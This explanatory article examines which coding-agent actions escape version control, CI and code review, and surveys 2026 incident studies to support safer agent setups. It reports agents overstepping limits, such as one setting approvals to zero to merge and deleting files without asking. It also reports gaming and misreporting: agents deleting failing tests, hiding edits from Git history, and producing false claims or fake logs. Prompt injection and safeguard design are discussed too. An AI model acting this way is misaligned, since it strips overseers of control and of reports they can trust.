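# Which coding agent actions escape version control, CI and code review

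## What do version control, CI and code review check?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model chooses and takes actions, such as editing files and running commands, to complete a software task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that such products have millions of users.

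Version control keeps a history of a project's files. Continuous integration, or CI, automatically builds and tests each proposed change. In code review, a colleague reads the change before it is added to the project. All three work on changes to a repository, which is the project's folder and its recorded history. An agent can also delete a database, send a file to another machine or publish a new version of a website, and it can do much of this without producing a change for a colleague to read.

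### From an edit to a commit

For example, an online shop's checkout page might round sales tax the wrong way. A developer fixes the fault by changing one line in `tax.py`. The shop records its code with Git, the most common version control program, and stores a shared copy on GitHub, a website that hosts Git repositories.

At first the edit exists only on the developer's own disk. The command `git status` lists `tax.py` as modified because the file differs from the last snapshot Git recorded. Git can make this comparison only for tracked files, which Git's *Recording Changes to the Repository* defines as the files in the last snapshot plus any newly added files. Git lists the other files in the folder as untracked and leaves them out of its snapshots until someone adds them. A project can also contain a list of file names for Git to ignore, and Git normally leaves those files out of the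 listing too. Developers use this list for logs and build output, and often for files of passwords. That keeps the passwords out of the shared copy, but it also means the project's history won't show changes to them.

A diff shows the exact lines added and removed between two versions of the tracked files. For the tax fix, it shows one line removed and one added, and this is what reviewers will read later. Some files inside the project folder never appear in a diff. Git keeps its own records and settings in a hidden subfolder, which can also hold scripts called hooks that run automatically when a developer commits or uploads work. Docker's *Workspace trust*, a guide to running agents in isolation, warns that hooks do not show up in `git diff` and that users should check them separately.

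To record the fix, the developer stages the file and then commits. Staging copies the file's current content into the next commit, which is a saved snapshot that anyone on the project can compare with later versions or go back to. If the developer edits `tax.py` again before committing, the commit won't include the second edit unless they stage it too.

By default, Git blocks nothing at this stage, so it records a wrong tax rate just as it records a right one. It does let developers restore earlier versions, but this depends heavily on whether a commit exists. According to Git's *Undoing Things*, developers can almost always recover committed work, even from a deleted branch, but work lost before a commit is probably gone for good. A developer who dislikes the edit to `tax.py` can restore the last committed version with one command, which discards the new line. A deleted untracked file has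 no earlier version to restore, according to Kansas State University's *Staging and Committing*.

### From a pull request to the live site

The developer makes the commit on a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect the rest of the project. Each repository has one default branch, usually called the main branch, which holds the agreed version of the code. The developer uploads the new branch to GitHub (a "push") and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the new branch into the main branch. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a pull request contains a description and discussion, the list of commits, the results of automated checks, and the diff, on which reviewers can comment line by line.

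Meanwhile, the push has started CI, in which a server fetches the branch, builds the software and runs the project's tests. GitHub's *Continuous integration* lists style checks, security checks and measurements of how much of the code the tests exercise as possible additions. Suppose the shop has a test that fills a basket and compares the tax with a known figure. If the new line is wrong, that test fails and the failure appears in the pull request. Without such a test, CI passes despite the error. CI also has to run the proposed code to test it, and commonly does so before any reviewer has read any of it.

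A failed test or an unhappy reviewer stops a merge only if the repository has merge rules, which are settings that require tests, approvals or named reviewers before a change joins the main branch. On GitHub, these rules are usually set through branch protection. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a team can require a certain number of approvals and name "code owners" who must approve any change to their part of the code. It can also have approvals lapse when the diff changes. GitHub records the diff at the time of approval, so if the developer adds a second, unreviewed line to the tax fix, someone has to approve it again. By default, protected branches also block force pushes, which overwrite a branch's history and can remove commits that other people have built on.

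These rules apply only if someone has turned them on. By default, they exempt repository administrators, and an agent using an administrator's account can be exempt too.

Once the fix is approved and passes its tests, the developer merges it. Undoing a merge is routine. GitHub's *Reverting a pull request* describes a button that creates a new pull request reversing the old one. The new pull request then goes through whatever tests and approvals the branch requires.

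Customers see the old tax calculation until deployment, which installs the merged code in production. Production is the live systems and data that real users depend on. Some teams deploy automatically after every merge, while others make the deployment job wait for a person to approve it. According to GitHub's *Managing environments for deployment*, a team can name up to six people or groups as reviewers, one of whom must approve before the job runs. Until then, the job also cannot read the secrets stored for that environment. These are typically credentials, meaning passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder act on a system, and the job would need them to reach the live servers.

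Required reviewers on deployments are a strong gate, but for private repositories GitHub offers them only on its Enterprise plan. A small company with private code on the cheaper Team plan needs another way to control deployments. Administrators can also bypass the gate unless the team turns off the setting that allows it.

Reverting a change undoes less after deployment than before. The team can restore the old code in minutes, but if the new code charged customers the wrong tax, somebody still has to work out the refunds.

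### How a coding agent works

When an agent works on the tax bug, its model only produces text. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the model's actions and applies permission rules to them.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs any requested tool call, appends the output to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user and no more tool calls.

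Anthropic's *Agent loop* gives a small worked case, in which a user asks for repairs to some failing tests:

1. The model asks to run the tests, and the harness reports three failures.
2. The model asks for two files, the code and its tests, and gets their contents.
3. The model requests an edit and another test run, and this time everything passes.
4. The model writes a short message to say that the bug is fixed.

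Zhong and colleagues note that longer jobs can run to hundreds of rounds. The closing message is the model's summary and may omit some of what the harness did.

The tool that the model calls determines what an action can touch. Harnesses come with tools for reading, writing and searching files. The harness implements these tools itself, so it can check each call and block any that reaches outside the project folder. When the agent edits `tax.py` with one of these tools, Git lists the file as modified and the new line goes on to the pull request, the tests and the reviewer, just as if the developer had typed it.

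A shell is the program behind a terminal window, where a person types commands to start other programs. Agents need one to run tests and build software, and some designs give them no other tool. The shell tool normally runs with the user's own privileges. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." That includes Git itself, programs that manage databases and cloud servers, and any script the agent has just written. The harness's rules for its file tools do not apply to these programs, because the harness does not implement them. It only sends the shell a line of text and receives whatever the program prints.

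Connectors link the agent to outside services, such as a bug tracker or a cloud provider. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for services to offer tools to a model. A call through a connector may change something on another company's computers without changing the repository. The harness may also have little control over the call. Bolin writes that Codex's limits on file and network access apply only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that MCP tools have to enforce their own restrictions.

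Those restrictions form a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems the agent's commands can reach. A sandbox may block outbound network access so that the agent can't send data to other machines. It usually leaves the project folder open, since the agent has to work there. By default, edits made by an agent in a Docker sandbox appear on the user's own disk at once, and Docker advises treating them like a pull request from an untrusted contributor.

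An approval prompt is a request from the harness for a person to allow an action before it runs. Claude Code has a manual mode that shows these prompts before file edits and shell commands, but as of November 2026, new interactive sessions in the terminal or the VS Code editor start in "auto" mode, according to Anthropic. In auto mode, a separate automatic check called a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky, without asking anyone. When the harness refuses an action, the model receives the refusal as the result of its tool call and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue.

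People other than the user can also steer the agent through what they write. The model reads everything a tool returns, including web pages and bug reports written by strangers. In a prompt injection, the agent follows text in this material as if it were an instruction from its user.

### One command that no reviewer sees

Version control, CI and code review all rely on a change being harmless until someone merges or deploys it. This is mostly true of source code. If a branch of a shop's code contains the wrong tax rate, the team can spend a week discussing it without any customer being overcharged, because the shop's servers are not running that branch.

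The assumption fails when the action takes effect the moment it runs. Suppose the agent finds that a test fails because of old records in a database called `demo`, and decides to delete the database and build a fresh one. The shop uses PostgreSQL, a common database system. The agent needs one line in the shell:

`dropdb demo`

According to PostgreSQL's *dropdb*, the command `dropdb demo` destroys the database `demo` and asks for confirmation only if the user adds an option requesting it. The command also does not show which machine it will act on. If the user does not name a server, the program uses the connection settings already present in the terminal session. Depending on those settings, `demo` could be a practice copy on the developer's laptop or a database on a server that other people use.

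PostgreSQL itself allows only the database's owner or a superuser to drop it, and the plain command fails while anyone else is connected. A busy live shop would normally have connections open, so the agent would have to add an option that tries to close them first. If the command succeeds, PostgreSQL deletes the directory that holds the data, and PostgreSQL's *DROP DATABASE* warns that this "cannot be undone".

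`git status` gives the same output before and after, because the records were never in a tracked file. Without a diff, there is nothing to commit and no pull request to open, so CI has nothing to test and colleagues have nothing to review, however strict the merge rules on GitHub are. Claude Code's undo function does not help either, because it restores files that the agent edited and, according to Anthropic, cannot cover databases or deployments. The shop can recover its data only if somebody made a backup.

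If the agent had put the same command in a script in the repository, for a deployment job to run later, the command would have appeared in the diff as an added line, and a reviewer could have asked which database it targeted.

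## How can you tell whether an action is covered?

An action is covered if its effect waits until version control, CI or code review has had the chance to stop it. The edit to `tax.py` is covered, since no customer pays the new tax until someone merges and deploys the change. An action is uncovered if its effect occurs without passing any of the three, as happens with `dropdb demo`. Much of what an agent does falls somewhere between, and five questions help to place it:

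1. Does the action leave a diff?
2. Does its effect wait for the check?
3. Does reverting the commit undo it?
4. Can the agent change the check?
5. Does the team see a record of it?

"The check" means whichever test, review or merge rule is supposed to stop a bad change. An action is covered if the answer to the fourth question is no and the answers to the rest are yes. It is partly covered if only some of its effect waits for the check, or if it goes through Git but one of the answers differs.

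### Why it takes five questions

All five questions are needed because, for each one, some action passes the other four and still causes trouble. A single question about diffs would be easier to remember but would miss too much.

Some projects keep compiled programs in the repository next to the source code. If an agent replaces one of these files, the new version goes through a pull request, the history records the change, and a revert restores the old version. But Git's diff normally shows only that the two binary files differ, so a reviewer who approves the change knows little more than which file was replaced.

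Even a readable diff can come too late to prevent harm. Suppose a shop publishes its website from the main branch after every push and has never turned on merge rules. An agent pushes the wrong opening hours straight to main. The one-line diff is visible to everyone and easy to revert, but customers may read the wrong hours before any colleague does. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's auto mode now lets the agent push to the main branch by default, so the repository's own branch protection has to stop a routine push. Earlier versions blocked all direct pushes to that branch. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue more generally in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a checkpoint placed after a payment or a sent message "records consent too late".

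The question about reverting matters most for databases. Teams usually keep migrations, the scripts that change a database's structure, in the repository. An agent might write a migration that deletes the `phone` column from the table of customers. A reviewer approves it, and it runs at the next deployment. If the column turns out to be in use, reverting the commit removes the script from the repository but doesn't restore the phone numbers. Reverting doesn't remove a committed password either, because it adds a new commit and leaves the old one, with the password in it, in the history. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* advises revoking or replacing the secret first, and adds that this may be enough.

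An agent that can't get a test to pass may delete the test in the same pull request. The deletion appears in the diff, takes effect only at merge, and can be reverted. But CI now passes because the test is gone, which misleads the reviewer. An agent with an administrator's account can also change the merge rules. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied 786 merged pull requests at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead and agents worked through people's GitHub accounts. On 29 September 2026, an agent session ran a script that set required approvals to zero, merged one pull request, and restored the setting ten seconds later.

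The need to record who decided on each approval is easy to overlook, because GitHub appears to do so already. From 3 October, Bashi AI left its merge rules on, and all 263 merges into main (not counting those by an automatic update bot) had a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through the lead's account. GitHub shows these as ordinary approvals by the lead. Manji had decided on some of the lead account's approvals and left others to the agent, without noting which. The merge rules were intact, so this isn't a case of agents changing the check. An approval that Manji had decided on would have left exactly the same record as one left to the agent.

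An agent's own log is weaker still. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), a coordinating agent had permission to delete one batch of files, then deleted similar files in two rounds without asking. In its log, the agent flagged one round and passed the other. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes a case in which the model kept its unauthorised edits out of the Git history.

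### Twelve kinds of action

The table below applies the five questions to twelve kinds of action. It is this reference's own synthesis and assumes a common setup in which the code is on GitHub, the merge rules apply to everyone, and the agent runs shell commands with the developer's privileges.

| Kind of action | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Editing tracked files | Covered | The diff shows the edit, colleagues and customers don't get it until the merge, and a revert restores the old text. |
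| Deleting untracked files | Uncovered | Git has no copy of the file, so there is no diff and nothing to restore. |
| Changing files outside the project | Uncovered | Git does not track these files. The change takes effect at once and may affect other projects on the machine. |
| Rewriting Git history | Partly covered | Protected branches reject force pushes by default. Other branches, and the copy on the developer's disk, have no such protection. |
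| Installing packages | Partly covered | The diff can show a new name or version in the project's list of packages. The package's code can run during installation, before anyone reads the diff. |
| Reading credentials | Uncovered | Reading a password changes no file, and no revert can take the password back from whoever has read it. |
| Sending network requests | Uncovered | Any data in the request has left by the time the command finishes, and Git keeps no record of it. |
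| Changing a live database | Uncovered | The records are not in the repository. Restoring them usually takes a backup. |
| Creating or destroying cloud resources | Uncovered | The cloud provider acts on the command immediately. The provider's logs may show it, but no pull request does. |
| Deploying | Partly covered | A deployment job can wait for a reviewer. An agent that holds the server's credentials can skip the job and install unreviewed code. |
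| Editing tests or CI settings | Partly covered | The diff shows the edit, but the edit changes the check itself, and new CI settings may run before review. |
| Posting or publishing under a user's account | Uncovered | Other people can read or download the material at once, and the record names the user. |

Anthropic makes a similar distinction in Claude Code. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because people can review them through version control. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes elsewhere on the disk all go to the classifier. The distinction isn't exactly the same, because version control doesn't cover ignored and untracked files in the project folder. Claude Code's undo function only partly makes up for this, since Anthropic warns that it does not track changes made by shell commands.

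The covered row has exceptions. Docker lists build files and editor settings among the files that can run code when a developer builds a project or opens it in an editor. If the agent changes one of these files, the new code may run on the developer's laptop before anyone opens a pull request.

The rows describe effects, and you can't always tell a command's effect from its text. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) notes that a single unrestricted shell command can reach the network, read secrets, rewrite Git history or install packages, which covers four rows of the table. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two projects in which a user asks an agent to clear out old build files. In both, the agent proposes running `make clean` and then rebuilding. In one project, `make clean` deletes only the `build` folder. In the other, its build file makes the same command also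 delete the source code and the Git history. Someone who sees only the command can't tell the two cases apart, whereas a request to edit a file contains the edit.

The `build` folder is usually untracked, so deleting it counts as uncovered even though a rebuild restores it. The table shows whether the usual safeguards could catch a mistake, not how much the mistake would matter.

Package installation is probably the most arguable row. By default, Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent install packages that the project already lists. The programmer Simon Willison objected in March 2026 that such a list may not fix exact versions, so an attacker who takes over a package can get new code installed without any change to the list. He cited an attack of this kind on the LiteLLM package that same morning. An ordinary build can also run malicious code. Zhong and colleagues describe a build command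 that runs a malicious package's script, which reads the user's private login key and alters their shell settings. If the project listed that package months ago, the new pull request shows none of this.

Seven of the twelve rows are uncovered, but this doesn't mean that most of an agent's actions are. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, nearly half of them in software engineering. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. That figure is a rough guide at best, because Claude classified the calls and could not see what happened after each one. It also leaves out uncovered actions that can be reversed, such as deleting a cloud server that somebody can recreate in ten minutes.

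### How a team's settings move a row

Cloud resources are the clearest example. Many teams describe their servers in text files in the repository, and a CI job creates or changes the servers to match. If only that job holds the cloud credentials, and it runs only on merged files, an agent that needs a new server has to propose an edit to a tracked file. This setup makes creating resources a covered action, but destroying them only partly covered, because reverting the file creates a new server without the deleted one's data.

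The team also has to know what can start the job. In some setups, a comment on the pull request is enough. Claude Code's classifier blocks the agent from posting comments that work as commands, such as `atlantis apply`, which makes an automation tool change the infrastructure.

For databases, the useful setting to check is usually the agent's account permissions. In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), who work for a security company, describe a team whose agents deleted temporary tables from production systems during ordinary debugging. Nobody lost any data, but nothing would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table. The paper recommends read-only access to production by default and a separate authorisation before any command that changes a database's structure. Such commands would still bypass version control, CI and code review, but the agent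 couldn't run them alone.

Settings can also reduce an action's coverage. Tracked edits are covered only while the merge rules apply to the person or agent merging them. Until 27 September, administrators at Bashi AI could merge without an approval, and Manji found that only 103 of 391 merges in that period had both an approval and a passing test for the exact version merged. The missing requirement was nearly always the approval.

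### A session worked through the table

The following session is invented. An online shop has a test server, where staff try out changes before customers see them, and its login page has stopped working. A developer asks an agent to fix it and goes to lunch. The agent runs on the developer's laptop with the developer's accounts and no approval prompts. It takes ten actions:

1. It edits `login.py` to correct how the site works out when a login expires. This is covered.
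2. It reads the password for the test server's database from `.env`, a file that Git ignores. This is uncovered.
3. It uses the password to delete every stored login session from that database. This is uncovered.
4. It installs a newer version of the package that handles logins, which changes one line in `requirements.txt`. This is partly covered.
5. The laptop's disk is nearly full, so it deletes an untracked folder called `old-logs`. This is uncovered.
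6. It changes the connection settings in the developer's home folder so that it can reach the test server. This is uncovered.
7. It edits `test_login.py`, where one test still expects the old expiry time. This is partly covered.
8. It copies the new code to the test server and restarts the site. Deployment is partly covered in the table, but here the agent has skipped the deployment job, so this one is uncovered.
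9. It reports a fault to the package's makers on their public website, using the developer's account, and pastes in an error message that contains a colleague's email address. This is uncovered.
10. It commits its edits, pushes a branch and opens a pull request. This is covered.

The pull request changes `login.py`, `requirements.txt` and `test_login.py`. Six of the agent's ten actions left nothing in the diff. The agent wrote in the description that login works again on the test server, and it does. CI passes, and the code looks sensible to the reviewer.

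The reviewer can't tell why login works again. Deleting the stored sessions may have been enough on its own. In that case the edit to `login.py` fixed nothing, and the same fault could turn up in production, where nobody has deleted any sessions. The uncovered actions make the evidence in the pull request less reliable, even though every line of the diff is accurate.

Rejecting the pull request would not undo these effects either. The test server would keep running code that nobody had accepted, the email address would still be public, and `old-logs` would still be gone.

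Agents do take unrequested steps like these. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested coding agents on several kinds of task. On system tasks, they made unwanted changes to their environment, such as installing packages or switching the repository to another version, in up to 53% of cases. The agents often still appeared to have finished the job, and a test of the end result did not detect the extra steps. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that researchers have the same difficulty as reviewers, because an evaluation can't count an action that nobody logged.

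In the invented session, only the harness's transcript on the developer's laptop shows all ten actions. It lists each tool call and its output. Luo, Gao and colleagues tested whether such transcripts help with code review in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026). They compared code by agents with reference solutions to build a list of problems, and measured how many of these an AI reviewer found. With the diff and the repository alone, the reviewer found 23.03% on average. Adding the full transcript raised this to 25.87%, and a condensed version that linked each point to its evidence raised it to 30.35%.

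These gains are modest and concern faults in the submitted code. The study did not test whether a reviewer would notice the deleted sessions or the public email address. A transcript can also be hard to obtain later because, as Manji found, Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days. For a command like `make clean`, the transcript contains the command and its output, which may not list the deleted files.

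## What do collections of incidents show?

The table of twelve actions shows where a mistake could get past the usual safeguards, but not which mistakes agents make in practice. Three studies published in 2026 collected hundreds of public reports of agents going wrong. Lost files and data make up much of the harm they found, and when an agent caused harm outside a test, there was usually no attacker. The studies can't show how often agents go wrong, because they left out the sessions that went well.

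### What each study counted

Zhong and colleagues looked only at misused files. They gathered 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, of which 205 were GitHub issues and most of the others came from social media, product forums and blogs. They excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 describe demonstrated attacks, and 83 describe flaws with no demonstrated effect. The percentages for harm are based on the 207 reports of confirmed harm or demonstrated attacks, excluding any that lacked the relevant detail.

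*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) covers every kind of unintended harm during ordinary use, but takes its cases only from GitHub issues. The study started with 16,586 issues about 13 coding tools and models. Three language models voted on which ones might describe a safety failure and kept 789, of which three human reviewers confirmed 547. One issue can have several labels, such as when an agent ignores an instruction, deletes a file and then denies it, so the counts per label overlap.

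Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, used AI agents to search the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They found 253 and kept the 199 that passed their checks, chiefly that a source confirmed the report and that an action the agent chose had caused the harm. Coding agents were involved in 67 of the 199, which also include incidents with agents that browse the web or make payments. Two language models from different companies labelled each incident, and a third settled their disagreements on 134 of them. But an author who checked 30 incidents at random agreed with the final labels for cause and attacker every time. The team rebuilt 96 of the incidents as experiments to test their causes.

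### Lost work and leaked secrets

Overwriting was the most common harm in the reports Zhong and colleagues studied, at 44%, compared with 39% for deletion and 17% for leaks of secrets. In one report, Codex replaced the contents of a 20,000-line file with a short snippet while creating a pull request. In another, a coding agent called Cline replaced a whole `.env` file with a single setting, and the user lost every other credential in it. A reviewer would almost certainly notice the first change in a diff, but the second normally wouldn't appear in one because developers usually configure Git to ignore `.env`.

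In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project to system files (15%), the user's own files (14%) or secrets (13%). One agent corrupted the settings file for all the user's connectors while installing a new one, then deleted the file and the access tokens stored in it. Another agent, trying to fix one missing file, removed all the programs the user needed to build software.

Users could easily recover from 31% of the harm, for example by restoring a committed version with Git. Another 29% took substantial effort, such as going back to backups. The remaining 40% was permanent, made up of 23% in which the user lost everything affected and 17% in which they lost part of it, such as the work since their last commit. Partly for this reason, the authors built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes back until the user accepts them.

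Al Hasan and Biswas labelled 134 of the 547 failures they studied (24%) as destructive operations, meaning the agent deleted data, code or system files without authorization. They labelled 100 (18%) as authorization bypass, meaning the agent got around an access rule, and 44 (8%) as secrets leakage. The most common label, applied to 221 failures, was for breaking an explicit instruction.

They also rated how serious each failure was on a five-point scale. They rated 176 as high (severe but recoverable with a lot of work) and 150 as critical (immediate and irreversible), together nearly 60% of the total. These ratings don't always match what Git can restore. In one critical case, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code, which Git could restore only if someone had committed them.

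Some of the serious cases involved no deletion. A developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month, gave no warning, and seemed to have finished the job properly. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

### Attackers and ordinary mistakes

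Wang and colleagues gave each incident a single cause, the one closest to the agent's decision. For the 67 incidents with coding agents, the causes were:

| Cause | Incidents | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | 27 | The agent followed text from a source such as a web page or an email. This is the cause behind prompt injection. |
| Wrong target | 21 | It acted on the wrong database, file path, account or the like. |
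| Unchecked authority | 6 | It took a high-impact step for which people would normally need a confirmation or a limit. |
| Instruction disregard | 6 | It broke an explicit rule from its user or owner. |
| Untrusted component | 4 | A tool or package was malicious, or changed after someone had approved it. |
| Failure escalation | 2 | Its attempt to recover from an error became the harm. |
| Goal overreach | 1 | It left the scope of its task, for example by tampering with tests. |

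Most of the 27 prompt injection incidents involving coding agents did no harm to an ordinary user, so their number in this table doesn't show that prompt injection is the main danger to someone using a coding agent. Across all 199 incidents, 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on a real product, and 88 of these involve an attacker. Another 72 are harm in the wild, meaning outside any test or demonstration. Of those 72, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. So at most two of the coding agents' 27 can be harm in the wild, and the rest must be demonstrations, companies' own tests or reports on attack campaigns.

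Wrong-target incidents show the opposite pattern. Of the 25 in the whole catalogue, 23 did harm in the wild. Coding agents account for 21 of the 25, so at least 19 of theirs caused real losses. Typically, the agent is doing what the user asked, without anyone having tricked it, and deletes a live database by mistake.

The 72 exclude a separate group of ten attack campaigns that the study took from threat reports by security companies and others. Even with all ten added, 62 of 82 would have no attacker. The contrast also has a lot to do with who does the reporting. Security researchers look for attacks, so almost everything they demonstrate involves an attacker. An agent accidentally deleting the wrong folder is less of a discovery, and usually the person who lost the folder reports it.

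I would not conclude from the two prompt injections that real attacks are rare.

 A stolen password gives its owner nothing to report until somebody uses it.

### Which of this harm was uncovered?

None of the studies recorded whether Git, CI or a reviewer could have stopped the harm, but the answer is clear from some of their categories. In the table below, the percentages come from Zhong and colleagues, the counts out of 547 from Al Hasan and Biswas, and the counts out of 67 from Wang and colleagues.

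| What the study counted | Size | Covered or uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Harm outside the project | 42% | Uncovered. The project's Git history does not include these files. |
| Leaks of secrets | 17% | Mostly uncovered. No revert recovers a secret that has left the machine. |
| Overwriting and deletion | 44% and 39% | Unclear. It depends on whether Git tracked the file and whether anyone had committed the latest version. |
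| Destructive operations | 134 of 547 | Unclear, because the label does not separate committed work from everything else. |
| Authorization bypass | 100 of 547 | Unclear. The label shows that the agent broke an access rule, whatever it did next. |
| Secrets leakage | 44 of 547 | Mostly uncovered. The label also includes secrets that a model memorised in training, which could turn up in a diff. |
| Insecure code | 41 of 547 | Mostly covered. An unsafe database query in a tracked file waits for review like any other edit. |
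| Wrong target | 21 of 67 | Unclear. A live database is outside Git, but a wrong path may lead to a tracked file. |
| Untrusted instruction | 27 of 67 | Unclear. Injected text can ask for any kind of action. |

The 42% is the most useful of these figures, but it is a minimum. Version control doesn't protect ignored files or uncommitted edits, even though they are inside the project folder, so some of the other 58% must be unprotected too. Adding the 17% for leaks would count some reports twice, because the 42% already includes secrets.

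The evidence is better on whether agents leave an honest record. Among reports that described the agent's reaction, Zhong and colleagues found that 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% recognised the harm and apologised, and 11% made false statements about it, such as inventing test results. Al Hasan and Biswas found 86 failures in which the agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had, and 53 in which it produced fake evidence, such as a made-up log. They call the unsupported claims "deception" based on the text the agent produced, and make no claim about intent. A reviewer who relies on the agent's description of a pull request can be misled whether or not the agent intended it.

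### What people report and what they don't

Users can only report harm that they notice. In the files study, 83% of users noticed the harm at once, 10% noticed it later, and 8% never did. The unnoticed cases typically involve an agent silently sending credentials to someone else, and they are public only because security researchers reported them. The true share of leaks is therefore probably higher than the study's 17%.

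Mistakes that the safeguards catch are missing for a different reason. If an agent puts the wrong tax rate in a pull request and a colleague rejects it, probably nobody will post about it publicly. Uncovered actions therefore seem to make up a larger share of mistakes than they do. These collections also can't be used to measure how well code review works, because the mistakes it stops don't become incidents. A few covered mistakes do get in because they annoy people. One user complained that Claude Code had written 1,489 lines of documentation that the project's rules forbade.

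The numbers for individual products are even less reliable. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the 290 reports in the files study, more than any other product. Anthropic's products appear in 53 of the 199 incidents that Wang and colleagues kept, and OpenAI's appear in 50. Claude Code has many users and a busy public issue page, which could raise its count. Both companies also publish incidents from their own tests, which count towards these totals, so a company that published none would look safer.

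Incident counts are also a weak measure of how agents change over time. Wang and colleagues found 63 eligible incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 to 77. Agents had more users and more press coverage in 2026, so this rise would be unsurprising even if each agent had become less likely to cause an incident. Older reports may also describe faults that are much less common in newer models. Al Hasan and Biswas counted 22 cases in September 2025 of agents losing track of earlier instructions or the state of the project, and only 5 in January 2026. They suspect that models with longer memories helped, but couldn't confirm it because issues often don't name the model's version.

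The counts from the three collections also cannot simply be added together. Two of the collections draw heavily on the Claude Code issue page over overlapping periods, so some cases may appear in both. The files study and the web search each include a case in which an agent destroyed documents stored in iCloud, and these may be the same event. A collection's size also depends on which incidents it accepts. According to Wang and colleagues, the research group METR lists 44 agent incidents, while the Agent Incident Registry has 487 records.

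### The Swedish television season

In October 2026, several outlets blamed an AI agent for the loss of a finished season of a Swedish reality show. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described an agent with access to the production server, and Landymore's *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (2026) reported the same thing on 14 October. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim as disputed that same day. The first two headlines were hedged, with "reportedly" and "blamed", but anyone counting incidents from the news would have counted this one.

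The broadcaster, TV4, instead blamed human error and a failed backup, according to Prada (2026) in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*. The show, *The Challenge Sverige*, needed a complete re-edit, which delayed its premiere until 2027. On 19 October, Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 denied a rogue agent had deleted the footage.

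The correction rests on TV4's own investigation, which is still better evidence than an unconfirmed headline. A person's mistaken deletion on a server escapes code review just as an agent's does. The failed backup may be the more useful part of the story for a team deciding what to protect.

Wang and colleagues checked 253 records against their sources and found that the sources contradicted only two, including this one. They confirmed 168 as recorded and could not confirm 7. The other 76, or 30%, needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Some of these errors may have come from the AI agents that wrote the records and not from the news. A wrong model name can attribute a failure to a product that wasn't involved. After these checks, 29 of the 199 eligible incidents still relied on news coverage alone.

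### Why the counts don't give a rate

The three collections can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because they include only some of the harmful actions and don't record how many actions agents took in total.

Al Hasan and Biswas found that bug fixing and setup work account for over 65% of reported failures, but their data can't support their claim that the freedom to change a codebase "significantly increases the likelihood" of a breakdown. If bug fixing and setup make up 65% of the work people give to agents, they would produce 65% of the failures even if they were no riskier than other tasks. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that they cannot estimate how likely a failure is for each kind of task.

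Collections of incidents are more reliable for comparing failures with each other, because this doesn't require knowing how many sessions went well. About 65% of the bug-fixing failures and 68% of the setup failures were high or critical in severity, while more than half of the failures in documentation and optimization work were medium or lower. Selective reporting could distort this comparison too.

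Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls comes closest to a count of all actions. About 8,000 of those calls appeared irreversible, far more than all the incidents in the three collections. But most of them may have been what the user wanted, since a correctly sent email is irreversible too. The sample covers only Anthropic's customers, so it can't simply be used as the total number of actions for incidents that involve Codex or Cursor. To calculate a rate of harm from the sample, someone would have to find out what each call did after it ran.

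## What happens when a shell command destroys files or Git history?

Overwritten and deleted files made up most of the harm in the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. How much of it Git can repair depends on what the user had committed and whether the command also damaged Git's records.

### What Git can bring back

Suppose an agent working on the shop's website tries to delete one old folder but empties the whole project folder instead, except for the hidden `.git` folder where Git keeps the history. The developer can restore the last committed version of `tax.py`. Any later edits are lost, although Git may still have a copy of those the developer had staged. Untracked files such as `.env` are gone, as are any personal documents the command reached.

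Some losses look worse than they are. *Claude Code ate my repo* describes a project whose files all showed up in the editor as untracked. A single commit, in which Claude was probably involved, had removed 876 files from tracking and left only 7. But the files were still on the disk and the earlier commits were intact, so Git could restore everything.

Git's own commands can also destroy work. `git reset --hard` returns every tracked file to the last commit and discards newer edits without a confirmation prompt. In *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, yurukusa writes that three unconnected users reported between 25 April and 8 May 2026 that Claude Code had destroyed their uncommitted work with Git commands.

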